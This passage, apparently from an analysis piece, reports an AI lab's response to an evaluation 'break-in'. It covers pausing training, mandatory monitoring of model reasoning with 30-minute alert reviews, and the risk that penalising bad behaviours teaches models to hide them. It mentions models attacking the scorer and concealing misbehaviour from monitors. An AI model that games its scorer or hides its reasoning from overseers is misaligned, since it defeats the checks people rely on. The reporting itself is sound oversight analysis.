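OpenAI responded much more strongly after the break-in. It called the incident a "warning shot", locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

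This goes further than Magma, which keeps training throughout Cotra's story. But OpenAI is also training its models against the behaviours that contributed to the incident, which could make the problem worse if models learn only to hide them. Some of the new training should avoid this better than a simple penalty would. For example, OpenAI is rewarding models for recognising that a task is broken and stopping safely, which gives them less reason to attack the scorer.

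In its post about the UK institute's tests, OpenAI also promised to bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other AI labs to make high-risk evaluations safer. Safer evaluations would make another break-in less likely, but they wouldn't change the models' goals.
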